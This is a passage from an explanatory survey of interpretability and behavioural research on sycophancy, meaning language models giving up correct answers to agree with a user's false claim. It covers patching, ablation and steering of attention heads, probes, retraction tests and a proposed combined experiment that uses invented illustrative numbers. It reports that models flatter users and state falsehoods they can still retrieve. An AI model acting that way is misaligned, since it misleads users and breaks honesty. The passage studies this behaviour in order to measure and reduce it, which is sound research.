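Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Researchers save activations from the neutral prompt, run the model on the misleading prompt, and swap the saved values in. If the lead is the correct answer's score minus the suggested answer's score, then

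recovery = (lead after patch − lead when misled) / (lead with neutral prompt − lead when misled)

In the earlier example, Canberra leads Sydney by 2 with the neutral prompt and trails by 1 after the false claim. A patch that puts Canberra back ahead by 1.4 gives a recovery of 0.8. Like push, recovery doesn't show whether Canberra's score rose or Sydney's fell.

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero. The component is often an attention head, one of the attention operations that run in parallel in each layer. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations.

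Patching activations from the neutral run into the misled run may itself supply the right answer, in which case a corrected output doesn't show whether the answer had survived in the misled run. Ablation adds no information about the question, so a corrected output after ablation is better evidence that the answer had survived.

### From the correct option to the last token

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on science questions from MMLU. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly both before and after they swapped the letters or the texts of the options. In Llama, a user's opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)" could change the answer from right to wrong on 32.8% of the remaining questions. The team then analysed the questions where the answer changed.

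With the neutral prompt, Llama's representation at the last token does not distinguish between the options up to layer 16 of 32. From layer 17, a group of attention heads copies information from the correct option to the last token, and the logit lens shows that option's probability rising sharply. When the prompt includes the user's opinion, the probability of the user's option rises instead, at the same depth.

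To find out when the opinion enters, the team patched the last token's activations from the neutral run into two other runs, one layer at a time. One run included the opinion. The other had no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, so the right answer might move from D to B. In the swapped run, patching had almost no effect before layer 17, because the neutral run had not yet retrieved an answer to copy. In the opinion run, patching began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12, so the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

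Patching single heads showed that, before layer 17, a small group of heads had a strong effect only in the run with the user's opinion. Probes could decode the user's option from these "opinion heads" but found little trace of the correct one. The later heads had similar effects in both runs and carried whichever answer the model was about to give.

The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to an option instead of the answer. Copying their output into a run on an unrelated question raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying the later heads' output did. A pointer would behave this way because the option it points to is missing from the new question. Eight of the ten strongest heads were also the same when the user described the wrong option without using any of its words.

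### What comes back after the opinion is gone

Patching the four strongest opinion heads cut how often Llama gave the user's answer on these questions from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was more spread out in the other two models, where patching ten heads cut the rate to 18.6% (Mistral) and 23.0% (Gemma). In the neutral run, Llama's opinion heads carry little information about the correct answer, so the patch mainly removes the opinion.

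Ablating a single head, by setting it to zero, also restored the correct answer on up to 44% of the flipped questions in Llama, 16% in Mistral and 18% in Gemma. It lowered accuracy with the neutral prompt by at most 6 points.

A false claim can't change the model's weights, so some recovery was always possible. The experiment shows that much of the opinion's influence passes through a few attention heads. On the questions where the model recovered the right answer, nothing else in the misled run prevented it from doing so.

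### Blocked, outcompeted or lost

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, looked more closely at the retrieval step. They gave four families of open models persuasive passages for wrong answers. In Llama 3, a single head in layer 17 had the largest effect, and it copied whichever option it attended to. When the team restored only this head's attention pattern from the neutral run and left the content it copied as it was in the persuaded run, the correct option's probability rose by 42.1 points. Restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47.3 points.

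The correct option was therefore still there to copy, but the head attended to a different one. As in the stop-sign arithmetic, the suggestion is a competing signal. If it draws enough attention away from the correct option, that option doesn't reach the last token, so access to it is blocked.

However, the restored attention pattern also specified which option the head should copy, so this experiment can't show that the persuaded model still represented that option as correct. The team got better evidence by training a small correction to these heads on some questions and testing it on others, for which it had no access to the right answers. Accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 points across the four models, while the same training on random heads had almost no effect. The largest gain is too big to come only from avoiding the option that the passage promoted, because avoiding it and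 guessing among the other three would add at most 33 points.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, concluded the opposite, that misleading hints erase the correct answer. They gave models medical questions followed by a wrong hint from a physician. Probes trained on the neutral prompt identified the correct letter more than 90% of the time in Gemma 2 9B. On questions where the hint changed the model's answer, their accuracy fell to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

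The result doesn't establish that the hint erased the correct answer. With the neutral prompt, Gemma was about to give the correct letter on these questions, so the probes may have learned to detect its upcoming answer rather than the correct one. In that case, their failure would only confirm that Gemma's answer had changed, much as the first probe's failure did on opposite day. The hint also came after the question and options, so under causal attention it could not change the activations for that earlier text. In one example, Gemma worked out the correct laboratory values for a diabetic patient and then chose the physician's option, which contradicted them.

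Pushback that names no answer, such as "Are you sure?", may work differently. Chen and colleagues found that only four of its ten strongest heads were the same as those for a stated opinion. Several of the others carried the original correct answer, and the team thinks these heads suppress it. That would be closer to direct blocking, but the model's first answer is already in the conversation, so the heads may be reading it from there.

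### Patches that come too late

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, also traced provisional answers layer by layer. Across seven models, a user's wrong opinion won agreement 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preferences with and without the opinion separated between layers 16 and 19, which fits the later tracing study. The team measured preference with a decision score:

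decision score = (option's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

They concluded that a model with the opinion in its prompt never forms a strong preference for the correct answer. But an option's decision score can fall even when the option's own score stays the same. For example, if a false claim raises Sydney from 0 to 3 and Canberra stays at 2, Canberra's decision score drops from 1 to 0.67. Comparing the correct option at each layer with the options nobody mentioned would apply the logic of the modified test inside the model.

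Wang and colleagues then patched activations from the neutral run into the misled run at layer 32, the last layer in Llama, and sycophancy fell by 36%. The reverse patch raised it to 47%. The answer is largely determined by the last layer, so these patches mostly copy it from one run to the other. They could have these effects even if the misled run retained no information about the correct answer.

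In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) had three other models argue unanimously for a wrong answer, which made Llama 3.1 8B much less likely to give the right one. Patching in the full neutral activations at layer 18 or later reversed 96.8% of the drop in the correct answer's probability. They also tried two interventions that reduced the typical effects of the pressure without supplying the answer to the particular question.

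| Change in probability | Suggested wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting 100 features to their neutral averages | −21.9 points | +3.5 points |
| Subtracting the average effect of the pressure | −32.5 points | +10.5 points |

Most of the remaining probability went to other wrong options. Impairment would explain this, but the two interventions may also have come too late. They acted at layers 19 and 25, after the depth at which Chen and colleagues found that the same model begins to retrieve its answer, so the model may have had too few layers left to retrieve it again. Because sycophancy can fall without the right answer returning, researchers should report both the fall in sycophancy and any recovery of the right answer.

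### Information that a model holds but may not use

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues tested whether the places in a model where probes work best are also the best places to intervene. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions about common misconceptions, then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with 99.6% accuracy, but steering there barely changed how often Gemma abandoned correct answers.

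| Share of correct answers abandoned | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Steering selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

A probe can therefore detect information that has little influence on the answer, at least along the direction the probe has learned. In Llama, the random directions account for 9 of the 27 points by which steering the heads reduced sycophancy, so part of the effect came from simply disturbing the heads.

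After steering, the models still used something that helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than keeping every first answer. Before steering, Gemma kept the right answer on 31.1% of all questions and was right the second time on 42.6%, so it corrected a wrong first answer on 11.5%. After steering the heads, that figure rose to 17.7%. In Llama, it fell only from 12.2% to 10.9%. If steering had made the models keep every first answer, both figures would have dropped sharply.

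### Different models, different representations

A finding from one model may not hold for another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared factual sycophancy with opinion sycophancy, in which a model drops a neutral position and adopts the user's view. They trained probes to detect one kind and tested them on both. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a sycophantic reply higher than a non-sycophantic one.

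| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, a probe for either the factual or the opinion kind also works well on the other. In Llama, the factual probe is only slightly better than guessing on opinions. The steering directions for the two kinds are closely aligned in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84) but almost unrelated in Llama (−0.11), where steering with a direction from one kind has much less effect on the other.

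The probes used activations from the end of finished replies, so they may have picked up differences in wording. Baez and colleagues balanced topics and lengths but acknowledged that other differences probably remained. Still, the steering results make it unlikely that wording explains the whole contrast. A direction for yielding found in Gemma may not exist in Llama or have the same effect there, so it would need to be tested in Llama separately.

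### What a recovered answer proves

If the right answer returns after an intervention that could not have supplied it, the information was available to the model's computation. This doesn't show that the model believed the right answer while giving the wrong one. Mike could sincerely believe Maria and still go back to the hammer once she withdrew her remark.

Evidence that a model detects the falsehood bears more directly on what it believes. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found that many of the attention heads that respond to false statements in isolation also respond when a user insists on a false claim. Pandey concludes that the models detect the error and agree anyway. But a signal in some heads may not reflect what the model as a whole represents as true, and the doubts about truth probes also apply here.

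An intervention may also just push the model toward the correct option. To rule this out in the Canberra example, a researcher should choose the heads or direction using other questions, then apply exactly the same change to this one. Replacement values should come from unrelated questions, because activations from a neutral run on the same question could contain "Canberra". Changes of equal size to random heads or along random directions show how much any disturbance would affect the answer.

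Questions that the model gets wrong even with the neutral prompt provide another control. If the intervention only removes the suggestion's influence, the model should return to its usual wrong answers. If it starts getting these questions right, the intervention is adding something. The researcher should also test true suggestions, because an intervention that removes the influence of every suggestion will make the model ignore true ones too. This happened when Shapira and colleagues set a thousand weights to zero.

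Finally, an intervention can put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across many methods and is sometimes harmless, sometimes misleading. A patch may even succeed through a normally dormant pathway, a problem that *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) discusses. Zeroing a head carries this risk because its normal output is rarely zero. Replacing the output with values from ordinary runs on other questions keeps the model closer to its usual states. If "Canberra" returns with both methods, the result is less likely to be an artefact of the intervention.

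## Withdrawing the misleading context and watching what the model does

Researchers can also test for lasting effects without changing the model's internals, by withdrawing the false claim and asking the question again. The method comes from a memory experiment in which people went along with a group's answers and later learned that those answers were worthless.

### Errors that outlast the group

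In *Following the Crowd*, Edelson, Sharot and colleagues (2011) showed people a film in groups of five and then tested each person's memory of it. Days later, they took the test again in a brain scanner, this time seeing answers that supposedly came from the other four members of their group. On some questions that a participant had first answered correctly, all four answers were false. Participants followed the group on nearly 70% of these questions. The researchers then told them that the answers had been random and tested them a third time. Participants repeated the wrong answer in 40.8% of the cases where they had followed the group and returned to the right one in the rest.

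The team classed the repeated errors as private conformity, in which a person's memory has changed, and the reversals as public conformity, in which people repeat the group's answer but keep their own memory. The scans supported this distinction. Errors that lasted had come with more activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and social behavior, than errors that people later corrected. They had also come with closer coordination between the amygdala and the hippocampus, which people need to form memories. In a follow-up, *Brain substrates of recovery from misleading influence*, Edelson, Dudai and colleagues linked the same amygdala influence to less activity later in a frontal region that seems to help correct the error.

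These are correlations, and activity in the hippocampus is not by itself a sign of a changed memory. *Playing nice*, another imaging study of conformity, found more hippocampal activity when most of the group was right than when most of the group was wrong.

The behavior itself replicates well. Lazzaro, Weidinger and colleagues (2018), in *Social Conformity in Autism*, ran the procedure in about four hours, using word lists instead of the film. The 22 participants without autism made lasting errors on 27.0% of all the questions where the group was unanimously wrong. Edelson's 40.8% counts only questions where people had followed the group. Calculated Lazzaro's way, it would be about 28%.

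The test doesn't fully support the labels "private" and "public". Someone who sincerely trusted the other four would go back to the original answer, like Mike after Maria withdraws her remark, so a reversal doesn't mean that the person had only been playing along. Guessing also produces some reversals. Lazzaro and colleagues asked whether each word was old or new, so a person who had lost the memory would still return to the right answer half the time. People also forget some answers without being misled, which causes a few of the lasting errors. Lazzaro's team measured this ordinary forgetting with questions for which participants saw no group answers.

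### Why deleting the conversation proves so little

Deleting the conversation about Sydney and asking for the capital again just gives the language model the neutral prompt a second time, so it doesn't reproduce this experiment. The weights and the input are the same, so the answer has the same probabilities as before. The model will return to Canberra whether it was flattering the user, had accepted the claim, or had its access to the answer blocked. For Mike, the equivalent would be going back to the moment before he met Maria. Edelson's participants, by contrast, still remembered the group's answers when they took the last test.

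Deleting the misleading context is informative only when other stored information remains, such as an agent's notes or a chat product's memory. If the model still says "Sydney" after the conversation is deleted, the researcher should check that stored information for the cause.

A closer counterpart keeps the false claim in the context and adds a retraction. The table shows what to expect from each method.

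| What the false claim did | Conversation deleted | Claim kept and then retracted |
|---|---|---|
| The model went along with the user | Canberra | Canberra, unless the user still seems to want "Sydney" |
| The model accepted the claim as evidence | Canberra | Canberra |
| The claim blocked access to the answer | Canberra | A wrong answer, if the block outlasts the retraction |
| The claim entered an agent's notes without its source | Sydney | Sydney, if the agent doesn't connect the note to the retraction |

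A retraction can therefore reveal lingering interference, but it can't tell flattery from belief, because both should end when the claim does.

Edelson's team told people that the answers were random, which takes away the evidence for them without adding evidence against them. For a model, the message could be "A random generator produced the earlier statement about the capital." A model that fully accounted for this message would answer as it does with the neutral prompt, so the recovery formula for patching also works here, with the lead after the retraction replacing the lead after the patch. The retraction should come from someone other than the user who made the claim, because a user who says "I made that up" is also signaling which answer they would now welcome.

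There is little direct evidence on retractions in context. The nearest result is from Lampinen and colleagues, whose probe moved only part of the way back after Gemma criticized its own replies about chakras. Wang and Sun found that replaced values keep intruding on later answers, which also suggests that a correction may not fully cancel what came before it. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tests models for both gullibility to misinformation and resistance to valid corrections. A retraction test also needs both measures, because a model that keeps repeating its last answer will look badly misled after a retraction even if it can still retrieve the right one.

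Answers can also drift back without any retraction. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with models about controversial topics and then asked eight unrelated questions before checking the models' positions again. GPT-4.1 nano changed its position and then returned to the original one in 21% to 24% of trials, depending on the style of argument, even though the argument was still in its context. A control condition that replaces the retraction with neutral text of the same length would help separate the effect of the retraction from this drift.

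If the model still answers "Sydney" after the retraction, its own earlier replies may be the cause. The retraction covers what the user said, but the context may also contain a message in which the model agreed. The researcher can rerun the test with the model's replies removed, whereas a person's earlier agreement can't be undone. In a separate run, the researcher can also ask whether anyone withdrew the claim, to check that the model registered the retraction.

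### What an "implicit check" leaves in place

Some persuasion studies use a check that sounds like a withdrawal test. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models yes/no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech, then sent up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, they asked the original question again as a separate prompt and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the reply. They call this the implicit check and describe it as verifying genuine belief change. The protocol follows *The Earth is Flat because…* (2023), which also continued the persuasion until such a check showed a new answer or the turns ran out.

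How to interpret the check depends on what was still in the model's context. The paper says that the check's question and answer did not enter the later conversation. An appendix adds that the question came without the persuasion context, but the persuasive messages must still have been there. Without them, the model would have seen only a question it had already answered correctly, and with fixed weights it would nearly always have given the same answer. Yet Llama 3.2 3B kept only 4.3% of its correct answers on general knowledge and 1.5% on medicine. It is unclear whether the model's own replies were also in its context, because the passage about leaving out responses may refer only to the checks.

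The implicit check puts the question in a stricter format but leaves the pressure in place, so a model that goes along with the persuader can do so in this check too.

The format may even create some of the changes. In one published conversation, GPT-4o mini had correctly answered "Yes" when asked whether a short text approving of the alt-right contained implicit hate. The persuader argued that it didn't. The model began its replies with "No", apparently to disagree with the persuader, since it went on to explain why the text could lend credibility to extremist views. It was still arguing this way after the fourth message, but the check recorded a switch to "No". Huang and colleagues designed the check for such cases, reasoning that a model's position may shift even while it rejects an argument in words. But if the earlier replies were in the context, the model may have repeated the "No"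 it had used to disagree. Asking half the questions in reverse ("Is this text free of hate?") would distinguish the two explanations, because a real change of position would then produce a "Yes".

Repeated checks also inflate the count. If irrelevant text changed a model's answer 10% of the time, independently at each check, then four checks would catch at least one change in 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of conversations. A neutral conversation of the same length would show how large this effect is. On yes/no questions, a model can also be right by guessing. The team kept questions on which GPT-4o was at least 95% confident, but a much smaller model may not know the answers. This could partly explain why models gave up their medical answers most easily.

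When a system prompt told GPT-4o mini to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments, the share of correct answers it kept rose from 60.1% to 95.0%. This may mean the model could still retrieve the right answers, but with only two options, a model that rejects whatever the persuader says will be right every time, even if it doesn't know the answer. McCloskey and Zaragoza made this objection to warnings, and the remedy is again to ask for the answer without offering a list of options.

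### Stated positions and tool choices

Another approach is to keep the context in place and look at what the model does. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, recorded models' positions before and after ten rounds of debate or persuasion, or a long reading task. The questions covered moral dilemmas and safety for the conversations, and politics for the reading. The models also did tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies a view on veganism. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged which position each action reflected. The table gives the share of cases that shifted.

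| | Stated position | Action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, after persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5, after debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after persuasion | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, after reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |

Subtracting the shift in actions from the shift in statements doesn't reliably separate belief change from report bias. For GPT-5, it would count 43.3% as belief change and the remaining 29.4 points as report bias. For Claude Sonnet 4, it would give a negative amount of report bias, because its actions shifted more often than its statements. The totals also don't show whether the same cases shifted on both measures. If both measures cover the same questions, GPT-5 could have changed both its statement and its action on anywhere from 16% to 43.3% of them.

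The 72.7% figure is also the highest among five types of persuasion, and it comes from the type that relied on information. With appeals to values, norms, empathy or prominent figures, GPT-5's stated positions shifted in 61% to 66% of cases, while its actions shifted in 40% to 44% throughout. A yes-or-no position can also flip after a small move. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.4 points from its starting position under information-based persuasion.

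In GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, most of the shift in stated positions came within the first few rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation grew from two rounds to ten. With conservative texts, the shifts grew as the models read more, from 5,000 up to 80,000 tokens. Progressive texts usually had their effect early. The early change in statements and slower change in actions would be expected if a model first went along with its partner and was only later persuaded by the arguments. But a longer conversation also establishes the model's side of the exchange more firmly, and the model may act to match it.

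Geng and colleagues note in a footnote that neither statements nor behavior necessarily match an underlying belief, in people or in models, and they leave internal representations to future work. Their questions also have no original item comparable to the hammer or Canberra, because moral and political positions have no agreed right answer for the model to lose. The study shows that conversation changes what a model does as well as what it says, but it doesn't test whether the model can still retrieve a fact.

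### Persuasion before an unrelated task

Jeong and colleagues asked whether persuasion carries over into unrelated tasks. An agent first read an argument on a controversial topic, such as government rules on online privacy, and committed to a position. It then wrote code or researched a subject like how to quit smoking. A control group went through the same steps with neutral material.

In web research, agents took 56% longer after persuasion than after neutral talk (96 seconds against 61) and visited 16% more domains. But agents with no earlier conversation took 83 seconds, so neutral talk shortened the task by more than persuasion lengthened it. Neutral talk also changed the time more than persuasion did in coding, where agents spent 25 seconds after persuasion, 51 after neutral talk and 21 with no earlier conversation.

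Belief is an unlikely cause of these differences. Web activity rose about equally whether or not the agent had changed its position, and the combinations of persona and argument that were most persuasive did not reliably produce the largest changes in later work. The team also wrote a belief, a disbelief or a neutral statement into the context just before the task. Agents given the belief ran fewer searches than those given the neutral statement, averaging 3.2 against 4.3. Persuasion had instead raised the average, from 2.5 after neutral conversation to 3.1. If persuasion worked by giving the agent a belief, both methods should have changed the number of searches in the same direction.

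The experiment is good evidence that earlier conversation affects an agent's later behavior. It could not have tested whether the agent believed the claim, because nothing about quitting smoking depends on who should protect privacy online. A test of belief needs a task in which the right action depends on whether the claim is true.

### Why an action is better evidence, and how it can mislead

A model can express agreement just by saying "Sydney". To act on the claim, it has to work out what follows from it, often when nobody is asking about the claim. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) shows that conversation alone can be enough to produce a bare statement of agreement. DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 first resisted the claim that the Earth is flat, then asserted it once the user had turned the exchange into a matter of personal trust. The paper calls a belief central to the extent that other beliefs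 depend on it, as navigation, time zones and astronomy depend on the shape of the Earth. If a model says the Earth is flat but still plans a flight along the shortest route over a globe, the conversation has changed little beyond what the model says about the Earth's shape.

A model's actions can still follow a role or an instruction rather than a belief. The debaters in Geng's study were told to take a side, and a model that has defended a position for ten rounds may keep playing that role. Slocum and colleagues' prompted model wrote oven software that used a false baking temperature, then often dropped the claim when challenged.

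When a misinformed user makes a request, the agent's action may reflect what the user wants rather than what the agent believes. Suppose the user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and then writes, "Book me a flight to the capital." An agent that knows the capital is Canberra may still book Sydney because the user plainly wants to go there. A better task would be to post a letter to the Australian parliament, since the user wants it to arrive and it needs the correct address to do so. The agent should also have to supply the address from its own knowledge, because with web search it could find Canberra without having remembered it.

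The same task can make a retraction test more informative. After the agent has addressed the letter to Sydney, someone other than the researcher withdraws the claim that Sydney is the capital. The researcher then tells the agent to finish the job, but doesn't mention the address. If the agent answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital but still sends the letter to Sydney, it has the right answer but has failed to apply it to work already under way. A control run in which a colleague entered the wrong address would show whether the agent ever rechecks such details.

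### When training put the false fact there

Training on false documents changes the model's weights, so it could damage the original fact, and there is no conversation to delete or retract. Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that facts trained in this way often withstood challenges, but that those contradicting basic knowledge of the world were brittle and were represented differently from the model's genuine knowledge. These findings don't show whether the original fact survived. A model that answers "Sydney" after such training may have lost the fact that Canberra is the capital, or it may have learned a stronger response that hides it. Memory researchers have long used relearning to detect traces that people can't recall, and the same method could work here. The researcher would train the model on a few correct statements about Canberra, count how many it needs before it answers correctly,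 and compare that with the number needed for an equally simple fact it hadn't learned before. If the model relearns the fact about Canberra much sooner, and also recovers related details that the new training never mentioned, much of the original knowledge had survived.

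## What each test can tell apart, and how to combine them on one model

Like relearning, each of the earlier tests rules out some explanations for a wrong answer and leaves others open. A model that names Sydney after reading a false claim may have lost the fact that Canberra is the capital, or the claim may be blocking access to that fact. The model may have revised its judgment because it treats the claim as evidence. It may be agreeing with the speaker, or it may be playing a role or following an instruction that calls for the false answer. All five explanations predict "Sydney" on the original test, where the choice is between Canberra and Sydney. The table gives their predictions for the other tests.

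| Explanation | Modified test (Canberra or Darwin) | Second detail (water at the capital's centre) | Opposition instruction | Only a grader sees the answer | Probe | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost access † | A guess | Sydney Harbour or another wrong answer | A wrong city | Sydney | Canberra no higher than Darwin | A wrong city |
| Blocked access † | A guess, unless the list lifts the block | Sydney Harbour or another wrong answer | A wrong city, unless the block lifts | Sydney | Canberra lower than before | A wrong city, unless the block lifts |
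| Revised judgment ‡ | Canberra | Sydney Harbour | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney above Canberra | Canberra |
| Agreement with the speaker | Canberra | Lake Burley Griffin | Canberra | Canberra, unless agreeing is a habit | Canberra above Sydney | Canberra |
| Role or instruction ‡ | Canberra, or Darwin if told to answer wrongly | Sydney Harbour | Depends on the role | Sydney | Depends on the probe's training | Depends on the role |

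No single test reliably separates the two explanations marked †, or the two marked ‡.

A permanent block gives the same results as a loss on every test, so the researcher has to check whether the fact is still in the model's weights, its context or an agent's notes.

Revised judgment and role-playing are hard to separate because a model playing a character who believes the claim will also answer the follow-up questions in character. It helps to change the context instead of the test, by attributing the claim to a reference work and leaving out any earlier replies in which the model endorsed it.

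Agreement is easier to distinguish from revised judgment, but only if it stops at the question the user raised. A model that carries its agreement into related questions will say "Sydney Harbour" too. The audience test detects only agreement that depends on who is watching, and Shapira and colleagues found little sign of that in four models. The test is still worth running because *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such agreement in group discussions. It used tasks designed to separate conformity that serves accuracy from conformity that avoids conflict or gains acceptance, and up to five of the six models showed both.

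### What models make possible

A person can see the slides for the first time only once, so human studies compare different people or different objects. A model can answer the same question about the same fact with and without the false claim, and neither run affects the other.

Researchers can also read the exact probability of each answer. This matters because, as Yao and colleagues point out, a model changes its answer only when the claim more than erases that answer's initial lead. If a claim takes 3 points off Canberra's lead over Sydney, a model that started with a lead of 2 will switch to Sydney, while one that started with a lead of 4 will still answer Canberra. The second model looks more resistant from their answers alone, although the claim influenced both equally.

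Finally, researchers can change the model's activations and see whether the right answer returns, which psychologists could not do when they argued about Mike's memory of the hammer.

But a probe and a model's answer can also disagree when nobody has misled the model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the answers of six open base models and their further-trained versions. When the task was to judge whether statements were true, including negated ones, probes detected the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers reflected it poorly. Further training fixed this. So if a probe favors Canberra while the model says "Sydney," that is weak evidence of insincerity unless the gap between probe and answer is wider than with the neutral prompt.

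Interventions need the same caution. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a steering direction meant to target sycophancy captured agreement in general. Its side effects also depended on the prompt's wording. Steering reduced agreement with correct statements of hard facts by 30% under a neutral framing but by only 3% under the casual framing, the only one of three that produced much sycophancy.

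### What earlier signal-detection studies add

Several teams have used signal detection theory to separate a model's sensitivity from its response bias, though not to look for impairment after a false claim. *Beacon* (2025) treats sycophancy as a decision bias and measures it with forced choices. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. System prompts changed how readily models refused more than how well they told the two kinds of request apart.

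Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked open models whether it was wise to use a tool, for example a humidifier in a room that was very dry or dangerously wet. Most of the models seemed reluctant to act. The team then reversed the question for 16 of them ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "No" meant using the tool. In four models, the reluctance turned out to be mostly a preference for the word "No". In a combined experiment, a researcher who asks the yes/no question "Is the capital Canberra?" should therefore also ask "Is it wrong to say the capital is Canberra?"

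All the tests should also use the same temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials on three models and found that temperature changed measured sensitivity as well as the criterion. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2, the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better, even though one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. Cacioli also found that the evidence for right answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones. The simple formula for *d′* assumes equal variation, but the AUC doesn't.

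### One experiment with seven tests

No published study appears to have run all these tests on one model, so the following design is a proposal.

1. Choose facts the model knows. Ask each question with the neutral prompt in five wordings, with the options in different orders and once with no options, and keep only the facts the model always gets right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also limits its analysis to answers the model knows under a neutral prompt. Several wordings are necessary because, as *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes, changes in formatting alone can shift accuracy by up to 76 points. The model should also know the second detail and be able to answer the "Suppose Sydney were the capital" version.

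2. Write the contexts. The same false claim should come from a user, from a reference work, and from the model's own earlier replies. A control text of equal length should mention Sydney without calling it the capital. Another version should make a true claim, to check that the model still accepts good information. It also helps to include a claim with no value as evidence, such as Yao and colleagues' "I picked one of the options at random, and it came out B." A changed answer can otherwise be a sensible update, as *BASIL* points out.

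3. Copy the conversation after the context and run one test in each copy: the original test, the modified test, the second detail, the opposition instruction, the audience change, the probe and the retraction. Separate copies prevent the word "Canberra" on one test from helping the model on another. The retraction adds a message, so its control needs one too. Yao and colleagues used "Please give your final answer."

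4. Repeat every test with the control text. Each result is the difference between the misled and control conditions for the same fact.

5. Intervene on the facts the model got wrong. Choose the attention heads on other questions and replace their output with values from unrelated runs. Heads chosen on multiple-choice questions may also work on open ones, since Chen and colleagues found that eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same for both.

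The screening in step 1 is important but doesn't identify the cause of an error. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) sorts answers into four cells by whether the model was right without pressure and whether it kept its answer under pressure. It attributes the cases where a model abandons a right answer to a disposition to agree, but any of the five explanations in the table could produce them.

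### Two models with the same error rate

Models with equal scores can fail for opposite reasons. On a test of when to call a tool, Dong and colleagues describe two models with nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64). One rarely called the tool, while the other called it on most examples. The invented numbers below show how the combined experiment could reveal a similar difference between two models. Each model took every test on 1,000 facts it knows and made no errors in the control condition.

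| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test: chooses the suggested item | 40% | 40% |
| Modified test: chooses the novel item | 1% | 10% |
| Second detail: answer fits the false claim | 6% | 36% |
| Opposition instruction: wrong answer to an open question | 2% | 20% |
| Only a grader sees the answer: chooses the suggested item | 15% | 39% |
| Probe: suggested item scores above the original | 5% | 35% |
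| Retraction: wrong answer to an open question | 2% | 20% |
| Claim comes from a reference work: chooses the suggested item | 18% | 46% |

Model A mostly agrees with the user. It can nearly always find the original item when the suggested one is missing, its second answers rarely fit the claim, and it gives far fewer wrong answers when the user can't see them. The remaining 15% could come from habit or from the model doubting that the user is absent.

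Model B does worse on the modified test, and neither the opposition instruction nor the retraction restores all the right answers, so the claim blocks its access to some facts. It can still retrieve other facts but reasons from the claim instead. The claim has even more influence when it comes from a reference work, so role-playing or sycophancy is an unlikely cause.

### A small processing tree

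A processing tree can turn these percentages into estimates of how often each thing happened. With probability *i*, the claim makes the fact inaccessible. The model then chooses the suggested item on the original test, guesses on the modified test and gives a second detail that fits the claim. If the fact is still accessible, the model gives the suggested answer anyway with probability *y*. In those cases, it also applies the claim to the second detail with probability *a*. This gives

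suggested item on the original test = *i* + (1 − *i*) × *y*

novel item on the modified test = *i* × 1/2

second detail fits the claim = *i* + (1 − *i*) × *y* × *a*

For Model B, the modified test gives *i* = 2 × 10% = 20%. The original test then gives *y* = (40 − 20) / 80 = 25%, and the second detail gives *a* = (36 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 80%. The same steps for Model A give 2%, 39% and 11%. In numbers of facts:

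| Out of 1,000 facts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Access blocked | 20 | 200 |
| Access intact, claim also applied to the second detail | 40 | 160 |
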